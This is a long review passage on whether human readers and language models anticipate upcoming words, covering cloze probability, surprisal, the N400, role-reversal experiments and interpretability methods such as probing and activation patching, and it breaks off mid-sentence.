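# Testing whether language models plan ahead with experiments from the psychology of language

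## How readers and language models anticipate words

Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, have long disagreed about whether readers anticipate words. Most people find "kite" very easy to read in the sentence "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a kite," and there are two possible explanations. The first is prediction, or pre-activation, in which the reader activates information about a word before it appears. "Breezy" and "fly" may bring kites to mind, so that some of the processing is done before the reader reaches "kite." The second is integration, in which the reader fits a word into the context after it appears. "Kite" may be easy to read because it fits well into a story about a boy, a breeze and something to fly.

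People who study language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) face a similar puzzle. A model writes text a piece at a time, and researchers can often find information about words it has not written yet in the numbers it computes along the way. This could mean that the model is planning ahead, or it could be a by-product of the words already written, since anyone who knows that a sentence contains "breezy" and "fly" knows something about how it may end.

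In human readers, anticipation and integration can both make a word easier to process when it appears. Kamide (2008), in *Anticipatory Processes in Sentence Processing*, gives the example of "bridge", which might be easier to process after "The boy swam under the" than after "The boy slept under the". "Swam under" may have activated "bridge" in advance, or a bridge may simply be easier to fit into a scene with a swimmer in it, even for a reader who never anticipates anything. Kamide argues that several earlier experiments have the same problem. In one, people responded faster to "chopping" when they had just seen "axe". The experimenters took this as support for the idea that nouns lead readers to anticipate verbs, but integration explains the result equally well.

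For a long time, most researchers doubted that readers relied much on prediction. Ordinary text rarely narrows the next word to one choice, so a reader who kept guessing would mostly guess wrong. Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024), in *Prediction in reading*, say that opinion changed in the late 1990s. Part of the reason was that a prediction does not have to name the exact word. Few readers could predict "fly" in the kite sentence, but readers can be fairly confident that a verb is coming.

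### Cloze probability, surprisal and the N400

The standard measure of a word's predictability is its cloze probability, the share of people who continue a sentence fragment with that word when asked for the first word that comes to mind. In *Relationships between alpha oscillations during speech preparation and the listener N400 ERP*, speakers ended "I took my dog for a" with "walk" on 14 of 15 trials, so "walk" had a cloze probability of 0.933.

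Cloze measures low probabilities crudely, because any word that nobody produces scores zero, whether it is unusual or absurd. The measure also depends on the assumption, stated in *Morphosyntactic but not lexical corpus-based probabilities can substitute for cloze probabilities*, that people draw on the same probabilities when they produce a word as when they read one.

Surprisal deals with the first of these problems. It is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given its context:

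surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. Suppose that after "went outside to fly a" the word "kite" has a probability of 0.8 and "glider" a probability of 0.01. The surprisal of "kite" is −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits, and that of "glider" is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.64 bits. Halving a word's probability adds one bit to its surprisal, so words with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.005 differ in surprisal by the same amount as words with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. In a cloze task with fifty people, the words with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.005 would probably both score zero.

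There is also a theoretical reason to use the logarithm. According to surprisal theory, which Wong and colleagues attribute to Hale and Levy, readers assign a probability to every way the sentence could continue, and the effort of reading a word is proportional to how much it shifts those probabilities. Surprisal measures that shift. To calculate it, researchers need a probability for every word, including words nobody would give in a cloze task, and they now usually get these probabilities from a language model.

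The N400 is a brain response measured as a dip in voltage at the scalp, which begins about 250 milliseconds after a word appears and peaks at about 400. It is smaller when readers expect the word. Kutas and Hillyard discovered it with sentences like "He spread the warm bread with socks", where "socks" produced a much larger N400 than "butter" did. They later showed that, even among sensible endings, the N400 is larger when the cloze probability is lower. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*, cite reported correlations between the two of −0.9 or stronger.

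The size of the N400 seems to depend on how much the context supported the word that actually came, and the failed prediction of another word adds little. "The bill was due at the end of the hour" sets up a strong expectation of "month" and then breaks it, while "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the key" sets up no particular expectation. The final words produce N400s of similar size.

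Michaelov and colleagues argue that the N400 reflects prediction. They compared several explanations of its size and found that surprisal from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, explained it better than measures of how similar a word's meaning is to the words before it. This is good evidence that the N400 follows a word's probability, but weaker evidence that readers predict the word in advance, because they could in principle register its probability only after seeing it. The N400 also comes late enough that, in normal reading, the eyes have usually moved on to the next word by the time it peaks, since they rest on each word for only 200 to 250 milliseconds. Wong and colleagues say researchers still debate which stage of processing it reflects. Experimenters can avoid the timing problem by measuring before the word appears, for instance at the "a" or "an" before a noun, but attempts to replicate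 the best-known result of this kind have had mixed success.

### How a transformer writes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full mathematics, but an outline is enough to follow the experiments.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first brings information from other positions in the text into each list. A feed-forward block then processes each list separately. Both steps add their results to the existing list, so information from an early layer can survive to a late one. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

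A mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at "fly" therefore contains nothing that came from the word "kite", even if "kite" appears two words later, a guarantee that psycholinguists lack. If that hidden state contains information about kites, the model computed it from "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly" and from what it learned in training.

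At the last position, the model converts the final layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. It never changes earlier tokens, but the hidden states at their positions stay available to attention, so something the model computed at "breezy" can still affect its output ten tokens later. If a model does make plans, it could carry them forward this way without stating them in the text.

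### Probes, steering and activation patching

Researchers have three main ways of finding out what is in a hidden state and what it does.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a model's hidden states. To look for sentiment, for example, they collect the hidden states for positive and negative sentences, train the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and test it on sentences it has not seen. High accuracy means that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it, as Ferrando and colleagues stress. The probe may also have learned to do the task by itself, so researchers often train a second probe on scrambled labels to see how accurate it can be when there is no real pattern to find.

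Steering goes further and changes the model's behaviour. The researcher adds a direction to a hidden state:

new state = old state + α × direction

Here α sets the strength of the push. A common way to find the direction is to average the hidden states over prompts that show some quality and subtract the average over prompts that show its opposite. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction for happiness, which changes the tone of a model's reply even when the prompt is gloomy. However, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that the success of steering varies a lot with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer. A failed attempt to steer a model towards a word is therefore only weak evidence that the model had no representation of the word.

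In activation patching, the researcher replaces a hidden state with one from another prompt and observes the effect on the output. If a model is about to write "Italy" and a state copied from a different prompt makes it write "France", that state carried information that matters for the answer. Researchers can find where the information is by repeating the swap at every layer and position. Meng and colleagues scrambled the words "Space Needle" in a prompt, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and then restored the original hidden states one at a time. Restoring certain states at the words "Space Needle" brought the answer back.

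Unlike probes, patching and steering can show that a hidden state has an effect, but their results can also mislead. Ferrando and colleagues warn that some replacements, such as noise or a row of zeros, put the model in a condition it would never reach by itself, so its behavior then may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

### What is in question

A language model is built to predict the next token. The question is whether it also plans, which in the strict sense means representing words further ahead and choosing earlier words to suit them.

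A model writing the kite sentence itself might continue "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to" with "fly". The model may already represent "kite" at this point and produce "fly" because it leads to "kite". Or "fly" may just be a likely verb after those words, with "kite" becoming likely only once the model has written "fly a". A third, intermediate possibility is that the model represents "kite" early but the representation has no influence on "fly". The text is the same in all three cases. The high probability of "fly" doesn't help us decide between them, because the people who wrote the training text often did have a kite in mind when they wrote about a breezy day, and a model can learn the word patterns their planning produced without planning ahead itself.

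*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) makes a closely related distinction between "pre-caching" and "breadcrumbs". In pre-caching, training has led the model to compute information at one position that doesn't help predict the next token but will be useful later. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. The paper's experiments pointed mostly to breadcrumbs in small models, with pre-caching becoming more important in larger ones. A probe could find information about later words in either case, so a successful probe cannot settle whether the model plans ahead.

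Most of the psycholinguists' experiments study reading, so they are not a direct match for a language model generating text. The experimenter chooses every word in advance, and in brain-imaging studies the words typically appear one at a time in the middle of a screen, for 400 to 1,000 milliseconds each. A reader who predicts "kite" cannot make it appear, whereas a model generating text chooses its own words, and each choice becomes part of the context for the next.

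A language model can also be put in the reader's position. To calculate surprisal, researchers give it a finished text and record the probability it assigned to each word. The computation inside the model is the same as when it generates text, except that the next token comes from the finished text instead of the model's own output. Reading experiments therefore have a fair counterpart in models. They can show whether information about a word is active early, but not whether that information shaped the words leading up to it, because someone else had already written those words.

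### How far ahead speakers plan

For that half, the closer comparison is with people who are speaking. Speakers must plan ahead to some extent. *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope* gives an average rate for Dutch conversation of 4.23 syllables a second, or about 240 milliseconds per syllable, while preparing a single word takes about 600 milliseconds. If speakers started preparing each word only after finishing the last one, their speech would be full of pauses.

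Psycholinguists distinguish the message, which is what a speaker wants to say, from its wording. Speakers seem to plan wording only a little ahead. Estimates range from one word to one phrase, and *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning* raises the possibility that there is no fixed unit. Speakers can plan the message further ahead. Konopka (2025), in *Scope of Message Planning*, asked 51 English speakers to describe pictures such as a tailor cutting a dress. Half of the pictures included a second dress, so the speaker had to say "the long dress" or "the dress with sleeves". Speakers' eye movements were sensitive to the dress within 600 milliseconds of the picture's appearance, even though they could have dealt with the tailor first and did not begin to speak until around two seconds. They also started about 150 milliseconds later when there were two dresses.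 Speakers seem to have planned early what the last item was and that it would need further description, and left the details for later.

Brain recordings give a similar picture for typing. In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 35 skilled typists and trained simple decoders on the signals, much as one would train a probe on a model's hidden states. The decoders detected information about a word up to 1.5 seconds before the typist began it. Information about the context tended to emerge first, followed by the word, its syllables and its letters. However, the typists had briefly memorised each sentence beforehand, so they weren't choosing words as they typed. The recordings therefore show how far in advance a word becomes active in the brain, but they can't show whether a later word influences the choice of an earlier one.

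## Separating prediction from integration with controls for plausibility and frequency

Most evidence that readers predict words comes from measurements made after the word appears, such as faster reading or a smaller N400. These effects could also occur because the word is easier to integrate with its context.

Researchers sometimes acknowledge that their own results could reflect integration rather than prediction. In *Encouraging prediction during production facilitates subsequent comprehension*, participants alternated between naming objects that completed a sentence and reading sentences one word at a time. Predictable words sped up reading only on the words that followed, and the paper acknowledges that easier integration could be the reason. *The influence of prediction on bilingual language production*, a 2025 study of how quickly people name a pictured object after a matching or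 mismatching word, includes a similar caveat.

The ambiguity matters more because expected words usually differ from unexpected ones in other ways too. They usually make the sentence more plausible, are more common in the language, and are more closely associated with the words before them. Any of these differences could make a word easier to process, even for a reader who never predicts it from the meaning of the sentence.

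### Plausibility, frequency and association

After "You never forget how to ride", readers have less trouble with "a bicycle" than with "an elephant". "Bicycle" has the higher cloze probability, but riding a bicycle is also more ordinary than riding an elephant. Nieuwland, Barr and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable effects of prediction and integration during language comprehension*, use this pair to show why prediction is hard to separate from integration. They consider it certain that people can predict highly predictable words, but they doubt that prediction fully explains the close relationship between cloze probability and the N400.

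Experimenters usually control for plausibility by having a separate group of people rate how plausible each sentence is. They can then compare words that are equally unpredictable but differ in plausibility. Two such experiments found a smaller N400 for plausible words than for anomalous ones. This looks like an effect of integration, since readers had no particular reason to expect either. However, the plausible words may also have been closer in meaning to the context. And because all the words were unexpected, the comparison could not show how much plausibility contributes to the usual N400 difference between expected and unexpected words.

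Ratings also have a practical limit, because people can judge a word's plausibility only when it completes something meaningful. According to *Understanding words in context*, a study of children's brain responses to natural language, most words in its materials do not complete a phrase that can be judged this way.

Frequency is a confound because common words are easier to recognise in any context. After "She boiled the kettle and made a cup of", most people would expect "tea" more than "chicory". But "tea" is also far more common and four letters shorter, so they would probably read it faster even in a random list of words. The N400 also varies with frequency, and Wong and colleagues add that it varies with how concrete a word is and where it comes in the sentence.

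Experimenters can match their words for frequency and length, but this often introduces another difference, such as in plausibility. "Oil" is closer to "tea" in frequency and length than "chicory" is, but making a cup of oil with a kettle is implausible. Experimenters can also keep the word and change the context. Ehrlich and Rayner tried both approaches in a pair of eye-tracking experiments, one with the same word in two contexts and the other with two words in the same context. In both, readers skipped the predictable word more often and spent less time on it when they did look at it. Using the same word in both contexts fully controls for its frequency and length, but the contexts then contain different words, some of which may be more closely associated with the target.

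Association can affect the brain's response even without a sentence. When Coulson, Federmeier and colleagues (2005), in *Right Hemisphere Sensitivity to Word- and Sentence-Level Context*, showed people isolated pairs of words, the responses to associated and unassociated words differed. To study association inside a text, Delogu and colleagues wrote German passages with three versions, which Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, translate like this:

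- John entered the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu.
- John left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu.
- John entered the apartment. Before long, he opened the menu.

"Menu" is equally associated with "restaurant" whether John has just entered or left, but readers expect it only if he has just entered. Delogu and colleagues found that the N400 did not differ between these two versions and was larger only in the apartment version. A small N400 can therefore occur for a word that the sentence gave readers little reason to expect.

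Association is still different from integration, because "restaurant" might activate "menu" before "menu" appears, which would count as pre-activation. But that activation would come from a single word, without any use of the fact that John has left. An experimenter who wants to show that readers predict from the meaning of a sentence has to rule out association, either by having people rate how closely the words are related or by calculating their similarity from how they occur in large collections of text.

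### Predictability and plausibility in one analysis

Nieuwland and colleagues measured the properties of their words and included all these properties in one statistical model, rather than matching the words on every property. Their data came from 334 readers in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018), in which nine laboratories repeated an experiment on the articles "a" and "an". For the new analysis, they used the nouns that followed the articles.

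Each of the 80 sentences had an expected and an unexpected noun. One group of volunteers completed the sentences from the article onwards to provide the cloze probabilities. Another group rated the plausibility of each sentence, up to and including the noun, from 1 to 7. Sentences with expected nouns averaged 5.9 and those with unexpected nouns 3.8, so the typical unexpected noun was odd but not absurd.

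The researchers then fitted a regression to single trials, meaning one reader's response to one noun, instead of averaging over all the expected nouns and all the unexpected ones. In simplified form it was:

voltage = b₀ + b₁ × predictability + b₂ × plausibility + b₃ × similarity + b₄ × frequency + b₅ × neighbours + laboratory + reader and sentence differences + error

"Similarity" is how close the noun is in meaning to its context, calculated from text, and "neighbours" is the number of words that differ from the noun by one letter. The coefficient b₁ is the change in voltage associated with higher predictability when the other properties stay the same, and b₂ is the equivalent for plausibility. The researchers repeated the regression at each of 22 electrodes for every 4 milliseconds from just before the noun appeared until one second after. With about 6,000 regressions, roughly 300 would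 be "significant" by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they corrected for the number of tests.

Predictability and plausibility were strongly correlated, at 0.73, but the relationship was far from linear. Expected nouns were nearly all plausible, while unexpected nouns varied widely in plausibility, which helped the regression separate the two effects. By the standard check, overlap between the predictors made the variance of each estimate less than 2.3 times what it would have been with unrelated predictors, a tolerable increase with 334 readers.

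Predictability began to reduce the N400 about 200 milliseconds after the noun appeared, and its effect peaked at around 330. Plausibility had a smaller, later effect, which started at about 350 milliseconds, lasted until about 650 and was strongest over the right side of the head. Similarity had no significant effect once the model included the other two. When the researchers left plausibility and similarity out, the effect of predictability looked larger, as one would expect if plausibility accounts for part of the difference in a simple comparison of "bicycle" with "elephant".

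From these results, the authors argue that neither prediction nor integration alone explains the N400. Prediction alone would not explain why plausibility still had an effect after the regression had accounted for predictability, and integration alone would not easily explain why predictability had a large effect some 150 milliseconds before plausibility had any. They think the N400 reflects a series of overlapping processes, in which the reader first retrieves the word's meaning, more easily if the context has already activated it, and then combines that meaning with the rest of the sentence.

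The argument treats cloze probability as a measure of activation and plausibility as a measure of integration, and the authors acknowledge that neither measures only one process. A word with a high cloze probability may also be easier to integrate in ways that a rating from 1 to 7 misses. They reply that the effects of the two measures would not have had such different time courses if both measured exactly the same process. This seems right, but it shows only that there are at least two processes. It doesn't show that the earlier one started before the noun appeared, because the earlier effect began 200 milliseconds after the noun.

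The plausibility effect also deserves some caution. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and the effect shrank considerably when they allowed the effects to depend on one another, for example by letting plausibility matter more for unexpected words. It remained significant just after the N400's peak.

### An unexpected word from the expected category

Federmeier and Kutas (1999) separated prediction from plausibility by experimental design instead of regression, using passages in which the two should have opposite effects. In one passage, people want their hotel to look like a tropical resort, so along the driveway they plant rows of "palms", "pines" or "tulips". Palms are the expected ending. Pines and tulips are both unexpected, but only pines share a category (trees) with palms.

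"Palms" produced the smallest N400 and "tulips" the largest, with "pines" in between. Plausibility alone could explain this order if pines suit a driveway better than tulips do. But Federmeier and Kutas also compared passages that strongly suggested one ending with passages that suggested it weakly. People rated unexpected words from the expected category, such as "pines", as less plausible in the strong passages, yet these words produced a smaller N400 there. If the N400 depended only on plausibility, it would have been larger.

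Prediction explains this. A strong context activates the features of palms, and pines share many of them, so "pines" benefits from a wrong prediction. In *Electrophysiology reveals semantic memory use in language comprehension*, Kutas and Federmeier (2000) draw this conclusion from such findings and propose that the left hemisphere in particular uses the organisation of memory to activate the meaning of coming words, even though the strategy sometimes fails.

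A defender of integration can answer that a plausibility rating records a reader's final judgement, while the N400 may reflect earlier steps. When "pines" appears, the reader has to connect it with planting, a driveway and a tropical look. Any tree suits the first two, so integration could be easy at first and become difficult only when the reader considers the climate. To explain the effect of strong contexts, the defender also has to assume that these passages contain more material that a tree can connect with. That is possible, and the "menu" result shows that related words in the context can matter a great deal. But the prediction account doesn't need this extra assumption, so the experiment favours prediction without excluding integration.

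### Measuring predictability on the model itself

In a language model, the mask ensures that nothing the model computes before a word can come from integrating that word. Frequency and association are still problems, because they can raise a word's probability before it appears. Experimenters who test models therefore need to control for both, and they cannot simply reuse the numbers from human experiments.

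The main difficulty is that models now predict text much better than people do. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) describes how this undermined the use of models to explain human reading. In earlier studies, the more accurately a model predicted the next word, the more closely its probabilities matched human reading times. From around 2022 the relationship reversed. Words were more predictable to the newer models than to human readers, so the models underestimated reading times.

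Oh and Linzen blame two kinds of memory. The first is long-term memory for training data. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, learned from as many as 15 trillion. After a passage that mentions "the British astronomer Richard", Llama 3 gave high probabilities to the surnames of astronomers, including the correct one, Carrington. The most common answers from 41 people showed no such knowledge. The second is short-term memory for the current text. A model can access a word from thousands of words earlier as easily as the last one, and when a passage repeats, it may give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People also get better at predicting a repeated passage, but they improve much less.

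The evidence that memory is the cause is still mostly correlational, as Oh and Linzen say. Proper names are especially predictable to models compared with readers, and limiting a model's access to earlier words often improves its match with reading times. But for anyone choosing test sentences, the mismatch matters more than its cause. If an experimenter picks "Carrington" as an unpredictable word because nobody produced it in a cloze task, and then finds information about it in the model's hidden states, that may be no more remarkable than finding information about "kite" after "fly a".

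Oh and Linzen add that a cloze task would need many millions of participants to distinguish the probabilities of two improbable words, whereas a model gives the probability of any next word directly.

For a word further ahead, the experimenter can give the model its own cloze task by having it continue the same fragment many times and counting how often the word appears. Suppose that after "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to" a model gives "fly" a probability of 0.6, then "a" a probability of 0.9, then "kite" a probability of 0.8. The chance that it continues with "fly a kite" is

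0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43

so the model will write these words in about 43% of its continuations. It could do so without having represented "kite" at all when it reached "to", because each of the three probabilities needs only the words written by then. The 43% is a measure of predictability, and an experimenter needs it as a baseline before asking whether anything in the hidden state at "to" concerns kites.

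Frequency also needs separate treatment, because surprisal includes it. A word's surprisal is the surprisal it would have without any context, minus the help it gets from the context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word) − log₂ [P(word | context) / P(word)]

Suppose "tea" makes up one word in ten thousand of ordinary text and has a probability of 0.5 after "made a cup of", while "chicory" makes up one in ten million and has a probability of 0.001. The surprisal of "tea" is 1 bit and that of "chicory" is about 10 bits, but the context has made "tea" 5,000 times more likely than usual and "chicory" 10,000 times more likely. The whole gap in surprisal therefore comes from frequency, since the context helped the rarer word more. Frequency can also confound probes, which can score well by favouring common words, and tests of a model's choice between "a" and "an", since "a" is much more common.

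A model's equivalent of word length is the number of tokens in a word. Models often split rare words into several tokens, and researchers usually add up the surprisal of these tokens, as Krieger and colleagues did. Experimenters who compare hidden states would do better to use single-token words, because predicting a word's first token can differ from predicting the whole word.

Plausibility ratings are still useful for describing the sentences, but they may not match a model's probabilities. Kauf and colleagues found that language models reliably distinguish possible events from impossible ones but are less consistent at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. So a model may not assign a low probability to a sentence that people rate as odd.

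### Where surprisal fails to match brain responses

Krieger and colleagues used controlled sentences to test whether surprisal from language models behaves like the human responses it is supposed to explain. They looked at the N400 and the P600, a later positive voltage measured between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds after the word. The P600 grows when a word is ungrammatical or makes little sense, but association doesn't seem to affect it. Because the two respond to different things, surprisal could not match both.

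They calculated surprisal with three German models: GerPT-2 (176 million parameters), a larger version of it (876 million), and LeoLM (13 billion). They then used these values to predict brain responses in three earlier experiments.

In the restaurant experiment, LeoLM gave "menu" a noticeably higher surprisal when John had left the restaurant than when he had entered it. This is sensible, but it predicts a difference in the N400 that readers did not show. The smallest model matched the readers' N400 because it gave "menu" almost the same surprisal in both versions. Its surprisal depended on the word "restaurant" and very little on whether John was still there. None of the models captured the P600, which was larger in both implausible versions after accounting for its overlap with the N400.

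Another experiment varied association and expectation independently. In its sentences, a man either sharpened or ate an axe, and a clause between the verb and "axe" mentioned either stacking wood or watching a film. Readers' N400 was larger when the verb did not suit an axe, and also when the clause was unrelated to axes. The two larger models reproduced this pattern fairly well, although the clause had hardly any effect in LeoLM when the verb suited an axe. The P600 depended only on the verb, but the models wrongly predicted that the clause would also have a small effect on it.

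The third experiment removed differences in association by repeating the target word, "tourist", several times in an introductory paragraph. In the final sentence, someone dismissed, weighed or signed the tourist. The readers' N400 was the same for all three verbs, while their P600 grew as the sentence became less plausible. Surprisal from the two larger models predicted a difference in the N400 that the readers did not show. For the P600, all three models separated the plausible sentence from the other two, but none predicted the increase from weighing a tourist to signing one.

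Krieger and colleagues conclude that the P600 may be a better measure than the N400 of how unexpected a word is, and that surprisal from these models mixes expectation with association. This may explain why surprisal predicts the N400 so well elsewhere, as in the GPT-3 results of Michaelov and colleagues. In ordinary text, likely next words are usually also associated with what came before, so surprisal will track the N400, which also mixes expectation with association.

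The human experiments had only 26 to 40 participants each, so finding no N400 difference is not strong evidence that none exists. The results also conflict somewhat with those of Nieuwland and colleagues, who found no clear effect of similarity in 334 readers. But they did not deliberately vary association in their sentences, and they calculated it from text instead of asking people, so they may have missed an effect that the German experiments were designed to produce. The models are all small by current standards. If the trend from GerPT-2 to LeoLM continues, today's models should rely less on association, which would make them better at predicting the next word but worse at modelling the N400.

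Across the three experiments, surprisal significantly predicted brain responses in almost every test, even where it mispredicted the differences between versions. An overall correlation would therefore have made the restaurant result look like a success for LeoLM. Researchers who look for later words in a model's hidden states could make the same mistake. A probe that finds "menu" in GerPT-2 before the word appears might score well over a large set of sentences, but the useful comparison is between the sentences where John enters the restaurant and those where he leaves. If the probe finds "menu" equally often in both, it may have detected only the word "restaurant".

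## Reversing the order of words and associations

In the restaurant passages, replacing "entered" with "left" made "menu" unexpected without removing the association between "menu" and "restaurant". A role reversal goes further and keeps every word. These two sentences differ only in who did what to whom:

- The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served.
- The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served.

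Waitresses serve customers, so "served" is a likely verb when the waitress is the subject and an odd one when the customer is. If readers or language models predict "served" more strongly when the waitress is the subject, word association alone can't explain the difference, because the words are the same in both orders.

Researchers can also use word pairs associated only backwards, from the second word to the first, to look for processing that starts after a word appears. They can train models on reversed text to measure how much of a word's predictability exists in both directions.

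### Role reversals and the N400

*Prediction as memory retrieval* (Chow, Momma and colleagues, 2016) reviews two experiments that measured readers' N400 at the verb. One compared role reversals like the pair above with sentences in which one noun was replaced, so that "which tenant the landlord had evicted" became "which realtor the landlord had evicted". Both changes reduced the verb's cloze probability by about the same amount. Replacing the noun made the N400 larger, as expected, but swapping the nouns had no detectable effect on it. The swap did produce a larger P600, so readers noticed the problem, but apparently too late to affect the N400.

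The other experiment used the same words in both versions of a sentence but changed which nouns belonged with the verb. Readers saw either "The exterminator inquired which neighbor the landlord had evicted" or the same sentence with "exterminator" and "neighbor" swapped. The N400 was larger when the landlord had evicted the exterminator. A simple association between "evicted" and all the earlier words would not produce this difference.

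Chow and colleagues therefore proposed a "bag-of-arguments" account. A verb's arguments are the participants in the event it describes, such as the waitress and the customer. In this account, readers quickly identify which nouns are the arguments and use them, as an unordered set, to search their knowledge of events. A waitress and a customer suggest serving, so "served" becomes active whichever noun comes first. Readers only later use information about who did what to narrow down the candidate verbs.

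They compare this to arithmetic. "37 × 54 =" and "2000 − 2 =" both have the certain answer 1998, but the first takes much longer to work out. In the same way, a verb can be highly predictable to someone with time to think and still not be active in a reader's mind when it appears. Cloze probability is measured in people who have plenty of time, so it may overstate what a reader has predicted.

Nakamura et al. (2024) list similar results from several languages and from eye-tracking, along with some exceptions.

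### Why the roles seem to come late

Kim, Oines and Sikos (2015), in *Prediction during sentence comprehension is more than a sum of lexical associations*, accept these results but explain them differently. They think the words "waitress" and "customer" bring to mind a restaurant scene, including who normally serves whom. After "which waitress the customer had", readers may expect the sentence to continue "been served by". "Served" is then the right verb in the wrong grammatical form, which would explain both the small N400 and the large P600.

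Kim and colleagues also doubt that readers have too little time to use the roles, since the nouns appear many hundreds of milliseconds before the verb. They also point out that people produced the "predictable" verbs only about 25 to 28% of the time, which would count as a weak expectation in most studies.

Kuperberg (2016), in *Separate streams or probabilistic inference?*, objects to the idea that some processes are inherently fast and others slow. In the bag-of-arguments account, readers combine the meanings of the nouns before they assign roles. Some older experiments on ambiguous sentences seemed to require the opposite explanation, in which readers analyze grammar quickly and check meaning more slowly. A theory that changes the speed of a process to suit each experiment mostly redescribes the results.

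Kuperberg suggests instead that readers weigh each cue by how reliable it is. Most people know of many events in which waitresses and customers interact, and most of these involve serving. They know of fewer events in which a customer does something to a waitress, and those vary more (paying, criticising and so on). Readers of the reversed sentence may therefore rely more on the two nouns than on their roles.

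In their reply, Chow and colleagues tested this idea on their own materials. If Kuperberg is right, the reversed fragments should give readers an unusually weak basis for predicting any verb. Each fragment's most common completion made up 28.6% of responses for the normal order and 23.8% for the reversed order. Replacing a noun, which did affect the N400, lowered the figure from 29.3% to 22.6%. The reversed fragments were therefore no weaker a basis for prediction than the fragments with a new noun. This answers the objection well as Chow and colleagues state it, though cloze figures can't show how much weight a reader gives to each cue.

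Chow and colleagues agree with Kim and colleagues that event knowledge matters and say they never meant to deny it. The two groups disagree about why readers don't use the roles immediately. Chow and colleagues favor the explanation that people remember a waitress as someone who serves, not as a member of a general category such as "agent". Readers would then quickly recall restaurant events from the nouns, but would have to search through those events for one with the right roles. Chow and colleagues admit that they have no definitive evidence for this.

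Krieger and colleagues' German experiments suggested that association can reduce the N400 by itself. *Exploring Association-Masked N400 Expectancy Effects in Role-Reversal Constructions* takes up the idea that strong association may reduce it so far that any effect of expectation can't be seen. If so, the missing N400 effect would be much less informative, because readers could have predicted correctly from the roles without the N400 showing it.

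### More time before the verb

The main evidence that timing matters comes from Mandarin and Japanese, where both nouns can come before the verb. In the Mandarin experiment, readers saw the equivalent of "cop thief arrest" or "thief cop arrest", with a particle marking who did the arresting. The phrase "yesterday afternoon" came either before the nouns or between the nouns and the verb. Reversing the roles affected the N400 only when the phrase separated the nouns from the verb, and only for verbs whose cloze probability depended strongly on the roles.

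The Japanese experiment used two-word sentences meaning "the bee stings" and "stings the bee". Whether the bee was stinging or being stung had no effect on the N400 when the verb appeared 800 milliseconds after the noun, but it did at 1,200 milliseconds. The words were the same at both speeds, so the extra time must have made the difference.

Chow and colleagues argue that a delay before the verb could not matter if the important processing began only once readers saw the verb. This is right, but readers may have used the extra time to work out who was acting on whom, rather than to predict the verb, and then found it easier to notice that the verb did not fit. The result shows that readers do something useful before they see the verb, but this could be pre-activating the verb or just preparing better to integrate it.

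The evidence for the delay effect itself is also less secure than it first seemed. In *The role of syntactic and semantic cues in preventing temporary illusions*, Stone and Rabovsky (2025) tested 74 German readers with sentences like "which guest the moderator invited". The verb followed the nouns either immediately or after a neutral word such as "additionally" or a related phrase such as "to the panel show".

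Reversing the roles increased the N400 by about 0.53 microvolts after a neutral delay, 0.43 after a related one and 0.35 with no delay. Only the effect after the neutral delay was clearly different from zero. Stone and Rabovsky conclude that a neutral delay helps readers avoid the illusion that the reversed sentence makes sense. But the three effects are similar, and a comparison of the neutral delay with no delay was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 0.46 (1 favours neither hypothesis, and the researchers required at least 3 to accept a difference). The results fit a small effect in all three conditions at least as well as one that appears only when readers have more time.

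Another experiment found an effect of roles without any delay. *Context-Driven Expectations in Real-Time Sentence Processing* (Lee, 2025) used the waitress sentences and others from the original experiments, but mixed two tasks. On some trials, participants read a complete sentence and judged whether it was plausible. On others, the sentence stopped before the verb and they had three seconds to say how it continued. They could not tell in advance which task they would get, so they always had a reason to think about what came next.

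In the online version, with 49 participants, 88.5% of the spoken continuations suited the roles in the sentence or suited both orders equally well. Only 11% were verbs that belonged with the opposite roles. These answers do not show that participants used the roles immediately, because speaking gave them a lot of time. Verbs that suited both orders, such as "seen", took them more than 1,800 milliseconds on average, while roles began to matter at 1,200 milliseconds in Japanese.

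The brain recordings are more informative. Among 20 participants, the N400 was about 1.2 microvolts larger when the complete sentence reversed the roles (p = 0.028). For comparison, the N400 difference between ordinary predictable and unpredictable endings was 2.6 microvolts. Lee argues that readers generally do form expectations that respect the roles, and that errors occur when a verb arrives before those expectations are strong enough. The sample was small, and Lee did not test a group that only read the sentences, so the mixed task may not be why the effect appeared. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a missing N400 effect as a fixed fact about human prediction.

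### Role reversals in language models

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, gave language models three kinds of sentence pair from the human experiments:

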